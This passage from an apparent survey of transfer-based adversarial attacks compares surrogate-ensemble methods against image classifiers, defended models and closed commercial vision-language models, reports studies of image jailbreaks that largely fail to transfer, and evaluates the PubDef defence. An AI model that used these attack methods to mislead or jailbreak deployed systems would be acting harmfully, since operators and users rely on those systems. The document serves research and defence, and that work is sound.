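Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, tested LGV with 40 such variants, all used at every step. They also propose a method that saves checkpoints during ordinary training and keeps those with the smallest gap between training and validation accuracy, since a large gap is a sign of overfitting. The table gives untargeted success at 16/255 after ten steps, averaged over four convolutional targets and four transformers.

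| Surrogates | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| Four different networks, plain average | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| LGV, 40 variants of ResNet-18 | 85.2% | 29.1% |
| Checkpoints of ResNet-18 | 89.1% | 33.3% |
| Checkpoints of ViT-Tiny (transformer) | 40.7% | 45.9% |
| Checkpoints of both | 91.1% | 61.8% |

Against convolutional networks, LGV's 40 closely related surrogates had a success rate 33 points higher than four surrogates with different architectures, but against transformers their success rate was 8.5 points lower. The convolutional result somewhat overstates LGV's advantage, because two of the four surrogates were small transformers and LGV computed ten times as many gradients per step.

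Adding the transformer's checkpoints to those of ResNet-18 raised success by 28.5 points on transformers but by only 2 on convolutional networks. On transformer targets, the combination also beat the transformer's checkpoints alone by 16 points, so the two architectures together worked better there than either did separately.

LGV gained nothing from the same combination. Mixing variants of ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny cut its success on convolutional targets from 85.2% to 71.8% and left it at 28.8% on transformers. LGV had already worked poorly with ViT-Tiny, reaching only 28.6% on transformer targets, so the added variants may have been too weak as surrogates for their variety to help.

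Adding checkpoints can also make an attack worse. Li and colleagues ranked up to 100 checkpoints of ResNet-18 by their accuracy gap and added the least overfitted first. Success rose substantially, then fell when they added the most overfitted ones. They attribute the fall to overfitting, because an overfitted model has learned details of its training images that other models don't share.

The training schedule suggests another possible explanation. Li and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth every 30 epochs (passes through the training data), so the late checkpoints probably differ very little. Adding many near-copies shifts the average towards one version of the network. Suppose an attacker has ten independent surrogates and adds ten exact copies of one of them. T doubles to 20, but that one model carries 11/20 of the weight, and the effective number falls from 10 to 3.1. The experiment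 can't separate this effect from overfitting, since the late checkpoints are likely to be both overfitted and alike. A test that removed the near-copies but kept equally overfitted models from separate runs would separate the two.

The results for LGV also depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, with four convolutional targets, it reached 62.3%, against 91.7% for four separately trained networks and 99.9% for the selected checkpoints. Wang and colleagues observe that ensembles built from one network usually do worse than other ensembles, largely because their members are too alike. LGV's CIFAR-10 result fits that view, but its result on convolutional ImageNet targets and the success of the selected checkpoints do not. How the attacker samples models from a training run seems to matter as much as whether they all come from the same run.

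### Targets unlike every surrogate

*TransferBench* tests this cause most directly, by varying how the surrogates relate to the target. In one setup the surrogates come from the target's architecture family, in another they come from different families, and in a third the target is a defended model. The benchmark covers published attacks that originally used three to 20 surrogates.

Attacks transferred well from surrogates in the target's model family and much worse from ensembles of other families. When the surrogates didn't match the target, the published methods fell behind simple baselines. The researchers conclude that the surrogates' similarity to the target explains most of the gains that earlier papers had credited to better algorithms.

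Models from the same family are also the most likely to be redundant, yet they made the best surrogates for a target in that family. Their resemblance to the target evidently mattered more than their redundancy. An attacker who knows the target's family should therefore not drop models from that family for the sake of variety. An attacker who doesn't know it needs variety to raise the chance that at least some surrogates resemble the target.

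In *TransferBench*, submitting pictures and checking whether they worked did better than using the target's replies to adjust the ensemble's weights. Repeated attempts may also explain some of the 42 points that BASES gained from queries. Each query in BASES submits a new picture, so the attack gets up to 50 attempts, and some of the later ones would succeed even if adjusting the weights didn't help. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* reports using at least 30 times fewer queries than earlier query methods. That comparison shows the value of starting from surrogates, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reweighting them.

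Success also drops across model families. In *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (2024), attacks made only on convolutional networks transferred much less well to transformers. Adding convolutional surrogates still helped against transformers, though from a lower starting point. The momentum attack by Yang and colleagues fooled ViT-B and Swin-B on just over half of pictures with four convolutional surrogates and on more than 85% with 20. Those two transformers must share a good deal with convolutional networks, at least under the lenient conditions of an untargeted attack at 16/255.

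Architecture is one of several ways a surrogate can resemble a target. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 60 detectors, which classify images as real or generated, using each as the single surrogate against every other (3,540 pairs). Transfer was higher when two detectors had the same backbone (the network that extracts image features) or had learned from the same data. The exact backbone mattered most for one attack, and the pretraining and training data mattered most for another.

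The study warns that averaging over mismatched pairs can hide weaknesses that particular surrogates expose. Growth curves averaged over random ensembles can hide them too. The study also found vulnerabilities beyond closely matched detectors, so keeping a model's design and training data secret did not show that it was robust.

### Defended targets and matching robustness

Adversarial training produces the largest mismatch. Djilani and colleagues attacked two ResNet-50 models, one trained normally and one adversarially trained. They used untargeted attacks with a budget of 4/255 on 5,000 ImageNet images. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the model's answer, so the adversarially trained model's ordinary mistakes could not inflate the figures.

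LGV fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 90.1% of pictures and the defended one on 2.9%. BASES, which had ten ordinary surrogates and feedback from the target, reached 81.1% and 2.8%. The momentum attack with one surrogate reached 1.7% on the defended model, so ten surrogates plus queries added about one percentage point. Surrogates' gradients cancelling each other can't explain such low figures, because the momentum attack used only one surrogate. Stopping too early doesn't explain them either. In a run where the momentum attack fooled the ordinary model on 88.8% of pictures, five times as many steps raised its success on the defended model only from 10.5% to 12.7%.

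The target's architecture made little difference when the defence stayed the same. BASES succeeded on between 1.0% and 1.4% of pictures against four large models, two transformers and two convolutional networks, defended by a more elaborate form of adversarial training. These targets evidently differed from the surrogates more in their training than in their architecture.

A fifth large target supports the same explanation. It combines a robust model with an ordinary one and ranks second among the tested defences when attacked with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks used mainly to rank defended models. But several of the transfer attacks succeeded more often against it than against models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary component made it vulnerable because that component resembled their surrogates.

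They then replaced the ordinary surrogates with robust ones. The table shows how BASES and Ghost Networks perform against an undefended ResNet-50 and against Swin-L, one of the most robust targets.

| Attack and surrogates | Undefended ResNet-50 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost Networks, ordinary | 49.4% | 0.5% |
| Ghost Networks, robust | 18.0% | 8.2% |
| BASES, ordinary | 81.1% | 1.3% |
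| BASES, robust | 17.9% | 12.6% |

Robust surrogates raised success against the robust target but sharply reduced it against the ordinary one. For BASES, the researchers replaced ten ordinary surrogates with the robust networks WideResNet-101-2 and Swin-B, and success against the robust target, Swin-L, rose tenfold. Part of that rise may come from Swin-B, which shares the target's architecture and defence. Ghost Networks used only the WideResNet, a convolutional network, and still gained nearly eight points, so matching the target's robustness helped even when the architecture differed.

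LGV was an exception, gaining less than two points from a robust surrogate. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its extra training at a high learning rate erodes the surrogate's robustness. Its results on the ordinary ResNet-50 fit this, falling only from 87.4% with an ordinary starting model to 81.3% with a robust one. If the surrogate had stayed robust, LGV should have lost much more, as the other attacks did.

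In 2019, *Hybrid Batch Attacks* had already reported a benefit from matching surrogates to the target. Its ensemble of five local models transferred to an ordinary CIFAR-10 target 63.5% of the time, but to a robust one only 9.5%. The paper's best transfer to the robust target came from an ensemble of just two robust models. The larger ensemble did worse on this target, probably because the ordinary models pulled the average away from changes that would have worked.

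Whether a surrogate is robust seems to matter more than how robust it is. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack and tested how well attacks made on models at different ranks transferred to the other defended models. Across nine attacks, the correlations between robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the researchers conclude that robustness is not a significant factor. A correlation of 0.5 would be far from negligible, however, so the result is stronger evidence against a consistent effect than against any effect. It is also compatible with the findings of Djilani and colleagues, because they compared robust surrogates with ordinary ones, while all 68 of these models had defences.

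Against some defended models, attack success does keep rising as more ordinary surrogates are added. Liu and colleagues report that ensembles from their pool of 64 raised targeted success by more than 20% on two adversarially trained models, by more than 30% on DiffPure and by more than 70% on HGD, a defence that cleans the image before classification. Both adversarially trained models use older defences, one from 2016. With 20 ordinary surrogates, Yang and colleagues reached 97.2% and 95.2% success against two other early adversarially trained models, though at a perturbation budget of 16/255. These older targets apparently still rely on many of the features that ordinary classifiers use. The models Djilani and colleagues tested seem to rely on them far less, and nobody has yet measured whether 64 ordinary surrogates would do noticeably better than ten against those models.

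## What public model collections mean for closed systems

The argument that free models endanger closed ones has five premises:

1. Capable surrogates are free and numerous.
2. Success keeps rising as the attacker adds more of them.
3. The rise carries over to closed targets.
4. The attack costs little.
5. The operator of the target can't easily stop it.

If all five premises are true, keeping a model's weights secret gives little protection against transfer attacks, and that protection shrinks as people publish more models. Only the second conclusion depends on premise 2. If three public surrogates are enough to fool a closed model, it is already exposed, even if 300 would do no better.

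Premise 4 is the easiest to accept, because even an attack with 64 surrogates needs only minutes per picture on an old graphics card. Testing how well an attack works can cost more than creating it. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which attacks pairs of pictures and captions, tested 5,000 altered pairs on each open model but only 1,000 on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because of the cost.

### How many useful surrogates are free

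In 2022, Torchvision offered 56 image classifiers. Two years later, Liu and colleagues combined models from Torchvision and timm to reach 64. Huang and colleagues used at least 73 CLIP encoders, 64 of them as surrogates. Many more models are available on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish one.

Such a site has fewer useful surrogates than its number of files suggests. Many uploaded models do a different task from the target, and a slightly retrained copy of an existing encoder may add little beyond the original. Even carefully selected models can have much in common. Of the 12 CLIP encoders that Liu and colleagues chose for their commercial test, 11 are vision transformers and seven were trained on the same collection of captioned pictures, LAION-2B.

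Some kinds of public model are also scarce. *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports that it was hard to find public models for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet trained to resist attacks that limit the Euclidean size of the whole change rather than the change to each pixel. An attacker therefore has plenty of surrogates for an ordinary target but far fewer for a defended one, against which ordinary surrogates work badly.

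The measurements only partly support premise 2. Success against ordinary classifiers kept rising up to 64 surrogates, but the gains slowed beyond 16 CLIP encoders. The effect of future uploads depends on how much each doubling adds. Suppose the number of useful surrogates doubled four times, from 64 to 1,024. Success would rise by 32 points at the invented example's rate of 8 points per doubling, but by less than 3 points at 0.7 per doubling, the last targeted gain that Huang and colleagues measured.

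### Twelve encoders against six commercial models

Liu and colleagues tested premise 3 directly on six commercial vision-language models. They used their 12 CLIP encoders to make pictures aimed at the same five target objects as before, then asked each model to describe the pictures. The table gives the share of descriptions that mentioned the target object.

| Target model | Mean, ε = 8/255 | Mean, ε = 16/255 | Lowest and highest object, 16/255 |
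|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% | 52% and 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 86% | 55% and 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% | 42% and 91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% | 50% and 92% |
| Hunyuan-Vision | 47% | 84% | 53% and 95% |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 58% | 86% | 54% and 98% |

The six closed commercial models showed no more resistance to transfer than the three open models in the same test. The attack's average success rate against the closed models was 45% at the smaller budget and 82% at the larger, compared with 40% and 80% against the open ones. Secrecy could still help against an attacker who would otherwise use the target's own weights, but this test didn't measure that benefit because the attack used no gradients from any of the nine models.

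In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer a likely explanation. Most vision-language models first pass a picture through a vision encoder, and many use a ready-made one such as CLIP. A picture that misleads the public encoders may therefore mislead the closed model before its language component contributes to the answer. The companies don't disclose which encoders they use, so this remains a conjecture for any particular product.

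The target object affected the success rate more than the target model did. Cars were the hardest object to insert on all six models. On GPT-4o at the larger budget, attacks succeeded 47 percentage points less often with cars than with cats, while the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was 13 points. An operator testing GPT-4o would conclude that it failed almost every time if the tests used only cats, but about half the time if they used only cars.

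These rates come from the lenient scoring, under which a description can count as a success even if it mentions heavy noise. Liu and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which requires the description to say that the object is present and not to mention noise, poor quality or alteration. At a budget of 8/255, success under the stricter measure exceeded 30% for most objects, and they reported a difference of about 10% between the two measures.

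Under the stricter measure, success on the commercial models kept rising with the number of encoders, though the plot ends at 12. This is the most direct evidence that the growth, and not only a high success rate, carries over to closed targets.

In a later abstract, Liu and colleagues replaced their claim of over 90% success on GPT-4o with "80%+" for proprietary models such as GPT-4o. The lower figure fits the table better. At the larger budget, the success rate on GPT-4o was above 90% for three of the five objects, but the mean was 86%. At the smaller budget, it was below 60% for every object.

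The later abstract also describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet as having "exceptional resilience", but the table offers little support for this. At 16/255, the attack had its lowest mean success rate on Claude, but it still succeeded on nearly three quarters of pictures. At 8/255, it succeeded less often on Gemini 1.5 Pro than on Claude. The claim may rest on other measurements or on the stricter scoring.

### Three or four encoders against newer models

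All six commercial targets date from 2024 or earlier. Researchers have since attacked much newer models, mostly with fewer surrogates. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which uses three CLIP encoders and compares parts of images instead of whole images. According to the paper's full title, the attack succeeds over 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. On GPT-4o, this is at least as high as the 86% that Liu and colleagues reached with 12 encoders, though the two studies chose their target images and scored success differently.

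Transfer attacks still typically use small ensembles. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) lists the surrogates behind seven recent attacks. All seven use the same small CLIP encoder from OpenAI, and five also share two other encoders. The paper's own method, O-Attack, uses the same three models that M-Attack used 18 months earlier. The supply of public models has evidently not limited these attacks.

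*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces M-Attack-V2, an improved version of M-Attack that includes a fourth CLIP encoder. The paper tests both versions on models current in autumn 2026.

| Target model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 2.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 2.3 |
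| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 5.7 |

The improved attack gained 20 points on GPT-6 Astra. Huang and colleagues measured a gain of 3.9 points from doubling the number of encoders from 16 to 32. At that rate, a 20-point gain would take about five doublings, or more than 30 times as many encoders. The comparison is rough because Huang and colleagues sought a single pattern that would work on all pictures, and Zhao and colleagues changed which encoders they used as well as the method. Still, using a few encoders better has clearly brought gains that adding more might not.

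Part of the reason is that averaging over views of a picture does some of the work of averaging over models. Zhao and colleagues found that M-Attack's gradients from one step to the next were almost unrelated, even when the two steps used largely the same pixels. Their method averages the gradients from K overlapping views at each step. If σ² is the variance of one view's gradient and ρ the average correlation between the errors of different views, the variance of the average is at most

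$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}$$

This has the same form as the effective number of surrogates. With ten views and ρ = 0.1, for example, the average is as steady as an average of about five independent views. In the experiments, ten views were enough to improve the attack's direction, and 100 brought some further benefit. The similarity between successive gradients rose from near zero to about 0.2.

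Extra views can't completely replace extra models. If all the encoders share a mistake that the target doesn't make, it will appear in every view. Averaging over views and averaging over models remove different errors, so an attack that combined the newer methods with 12 or 64 varied encoders might do better than either approach alone. A growth curve for such an attack on current closed models would test premises 2 and 3 together, but none seems to exist.

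M-Attack's results also suggest that newer models can be much harder to fool. Its success rate fell from over 90% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, if the two papers count success in the same way. *On Success and Simplicity* also found that its attack, with ALBEF as the only surrogate, worked less well on GPT-5 series models than on GPT-4.1 series models. In that test, the target had to judge whether a picture and a caption matched, which is a different task from describing a picture.

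The trend is less reassuring for other developers. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a higher success rate on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on the older Claude 4.6 (69.2%). M-Attack-V2 succeeded 97% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5, well above its rates on the two OpenAI models, although Liu and colleagues' attack had succeeded less often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on GPT-4o. An operator can't assume that a ranking of models by robustness will hold for the next attack or the next generation of models.

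Older attacks work poorly on recent closed models. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests four of them, including the SSA-CWA attack that Liu and colleagues used, on 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures. Each answer is scored for its similarity to the intended content, and a score of 0.9 or more counts as a success. All four attacks had a success rate of 0.0% on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, two Claude 4.6 models and two Gemini models.

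The 0.9 cut-off is strict, but SSA-CWA would have done badly even with a much lower one. Its average similarity on GPT-5.4 was 0.033, and since scores can't be negative, at most 11% of the answers could have reached 0.3. On Claude Opus 4.6, where the average was 0.022, the limit is about 7%. SSA-CWA's 86% on GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to its performance on current models, though the test doesn't show whether it would recover with more encoders.

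The cut-off affects the newer attacks too. *One Attack to Fool Them All* compares O-Attack with an earlier attack, FOA-Attack, at many cut-offs. Both attacks' success rates fall as the cut-off rises, and many are close to zero at the strictest values. Many of the descriptions counted in a 60% success rate on GPT-6 Astra may therefore share only part of their content with the intended one, so the rate doesn't mean that the model completely mistook the picture in 60% of cases.

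Premise 3 is therefore well supported as a claim about how exposed closed models are today. An attacker with a few free encoders can still change the output of leading closed models for a picture, often in a chosen direction. The evidence that success on closed models keeps growing with the number of encoders is much more limited, and it comes from models that have since been replaced.

### Lower success on commercial vision services

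Attacks on commercial systems have been less successful in other tests. Mao and colleagues tested four image-labelling services with pictures altered using 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack. For object recognition, they altered 200 photographs with each combination, which gave 36,000 pictures. Each picture was made using a single surrogate.

A picture counted as misclassified if the service no longer returned the correct label or an equivalent, and as matched if it returned the surrogate's wrong label. The first two columns of results average over all combinations with a ResNet surrogate. The last column gives misclassification for random noise.

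| Service | Misclassified | Matched | Misclassified, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The match rate can exceed the misclassification rate, as it does for Aliyun, because a service may return both the right and the wrong label. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these figures, since the results depend on the ten classes they chose and how they matched each service's labels.

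The researchers regard the averages as what an inexperienced attacker could expect after picking a method at random. Many of the surrogates were weak, and some were trained from scratch on about 5,000 pictures. Some of the attack methods also make the smallest change that fools the surrogate, which leaves little margin for fooling a different model. BASES changed Google's top label far more often, but it had 20 surrogates and feedback from the service. The low averages therefore show that a careless transfer attack often fails, but not how much a careful attacker would gain from a second or a twentieth surrogate.

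The random noise is a useful control. Mao and colleagues moved every pixel value up or down at random by a tenth of the brightness range, about 25/255, and redrew the noise until it fooled a surrogate or they had tried 1,000 times. This gradient-free noise caused more errors on every service than the average gradient attack. Many of the errors probably came from degraded images rather than a weakness the models share. An untargeted result at a large budget is weak evidence of transfer unless the experimenters also report the effect of noise of the same size.

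Starting from a public pretrained surrogate raised the match rate by about 2 percentage points but lowered misclassification by about 1.8. The gain on the harder, targeted goal is substantial, because the average match rate across the four services was below 7%. Mao and colleagues also found that no family of architectures worked best on all the services, which gives an attacker who knows nothing about the target a reason to use several.

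### Image jailbreaks that fail to transfer

The most serious counter-evidence concerns a different goal, which is to use images to jailbreak models, making them answer harmful requests they should refuse. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, worked with more than 40 open vision-language models and tried to find image jailbreaks that would work on models outside the attacked set.

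A picture made on a single model always worked on that model and almost never on any other. The researchers also made pictures on three ensembles of eight models each. Every picture worked on all eight models in its ensemble and failed on every model outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one. So the optimisation hadn't stalled, and success wasn't near a ceiling. By the tests for a flat curve, the remaining possible explanation is that the target lacks the features the surrogates share.

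Even models with the same vision encoder or the same language model did not share the weakness, which limits how far the results on picture descriptions carry over. To change a description, the attacker may only have to change the vision encoder's output. To produce a harmful answer, the attacker must also use the picture to steer the language model, and that seems to depend on fine details of how the two parts fit together. A collection of CLIP encoders would then help much more with changing descriptions than with producing harmful answers.

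Jailbreaks did transfer between very closely related models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested models that had identical starting weights and differed only in some added training data. They used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the answers were. A jailbreak made on one model raised the scores of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model itself. Further training weakened the transfer, and a jailbreak made on a model after one pass through its training data had little effect on a version trained for three passes.

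When the surrogates were close relatives of the target, transfer improved as their number rose from one to two to eight, and with eight it came close to the maximum. The exception was a target whose training had an extra stage, which resisted even the ensemble of eight. The same ensemble size therefore had no success against unrelated models but nearly full success against most close relatives. *TransferBench* found a similar but less sharp contrast for classifiers.

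If a company trained a model from scratch and never released it, an attacker is unlikely to find eight close relatives of it. A company that retrains a public model for its closed product is more exposed, because the original and other people's versions of it may all be available. For such a company, the number of public relatives of its model matters more than the total number of public models.

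Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they claim only that serious efforts to find transferable jailbreaks mostly failed, not that such jailbreaks are impossible. They also tested ensembles of at most eight models. But success hadn't begun to rise at eight unrelated models, so their results show no upward trend to extrapolate to 64.

### Training a model against the public collection

The last premise is that the operator can't easily stop the attack. The operator can't remove the surrogates from circulation, but can also download them and use them for defence. PubDef, a defence proposed by Sitawarin and colleagues, trains a model on adversarial images made with public models so that it learns to classify them correctly.

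Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to every public model trained for the same task and can use any known attack method. The attacker may submit one or more finished pictures, but can't train or adjust a model or use a long series of queries to refine a picture. They expect the operator to handle query attacks by other means, such as monitoring or limiting requests.

The contest can be modeled as a game in which the attacker picks a public surrogate and the defender picks a model. In a small example with four surrogates, the defender trains four models, each to resist attacks from one surrogate. If both sides choose at random in the best possible proportions, the defender classifies 73% of the attacked images correctly. Training a single model against all four surrogates works better because the defender no longer has to guess the attacker's choice. That model's accuracy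 is between 90.4% and 96.3%, depending on which surrogate the attacker picks.

The main tests used 24 public models for each dataset and 11 attack methods on each model, for a total of 264 attacks per dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent without an attack and under the most successful of the 264. "Adversarial training" refers to the most robust public model with the same architecture.

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | PubDef, no attack | PubDef, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
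|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 88.6 | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 68.8 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet | 80.4 | 78.6 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 36.2 |

The undefended models had 0.0% accuracy under attack on all three datasets. PubDef kept most of its accuracy, and on ImageNet its accuracy under attack (62%, according to the abstract) matched that of the adversarially trained model without an attack. The strongest attack still lowered PubDef's ImageNet accuracy by 15.6 points, or about a fifth of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. On CIFAR-100, PubDef lost a third of its accuracy under attack, and the defense also lowered accuracy without an attack by more than 5 points.

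New uploads threaten this approach because the attacker may use a surrogate that the defender has never seen. PubDef's training used only three or four surrogates and one attack method, so it didn't include nearly all of the 264 attacks. Accuracy was lower under the strongest of the 264 than under the attacks used in training, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet.

Variety in the training surrogates mattered more than their number. Sitawarin and colleagues took one surrogate from each of four groups: models with ordinary training, models trained to resist noise and blur, and models trained to resist each of two kinds of adversarial change. Leaving out one of the groups could lower accuracy under attack by around 30 points. Raising the number of surrogates from 4 to 8, 12 or 24 improved accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered ordinary accuracy by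 about one point.

So the defender gained little from training against more than four well-chosen models. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transfer attacks from different surrogates are much more alike than researchers had assumed, and that a model that learns to resist a few of them will also resist most of the others. If so, a large public collection helps the attacker less than its size suggests, at least against a target trained in this way.

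Sitawarin and colleagues also ran all 11 attack methods on three small ensembles, each with four surrogates, one from each group. Combining surrogates brought no advantage. The best of these 33 attacks left PubDef with 91.7% accuracy, while the best attack with a single surrogate left it with 88.6%. The comparison slightly favours single surrogates, because the attacker could choose from 264 single-surrogate attacks but only 33 ensemble attacks. It also excludes CWA and other methods designed for ensembles, which they leave to future work. Tests with only four surrogates also can't show whether PubDef would keep attack success from growing as the number of surrogates rises to 64.

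The threat model lets the attacker submit several pictures, but the reported accuracy is for one fixed choice of surrogate and method across the whole test set. Trying several attacks on the same photograph would succeed more often if the attacks failed on different photographs. An attacker with enough money could also train a private surrogate, which the defender couldn't download.

Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 epochs of PubDef take about half as long as ordinary adversarial training, because the defender can make the adversarial pictures once and reuse them. But they tested it only on classifiers. Extending the method to a vision-language model would mean training that model on adversarial pictures made with public encoders. It could help that so many recent attacks use the same few CLIP models.

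PubDef needs a second defence against query attacks. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 8.8% after Square Attack made 1,000 queries per picture. Adding random noise to the submitted pictures raised this to 79.8%, but lowered accuracy without an attack to 88.9%. An operator who needs both defences therefore loses about seven points of that accuracy, compared with 0.2 points for PubDef alone.
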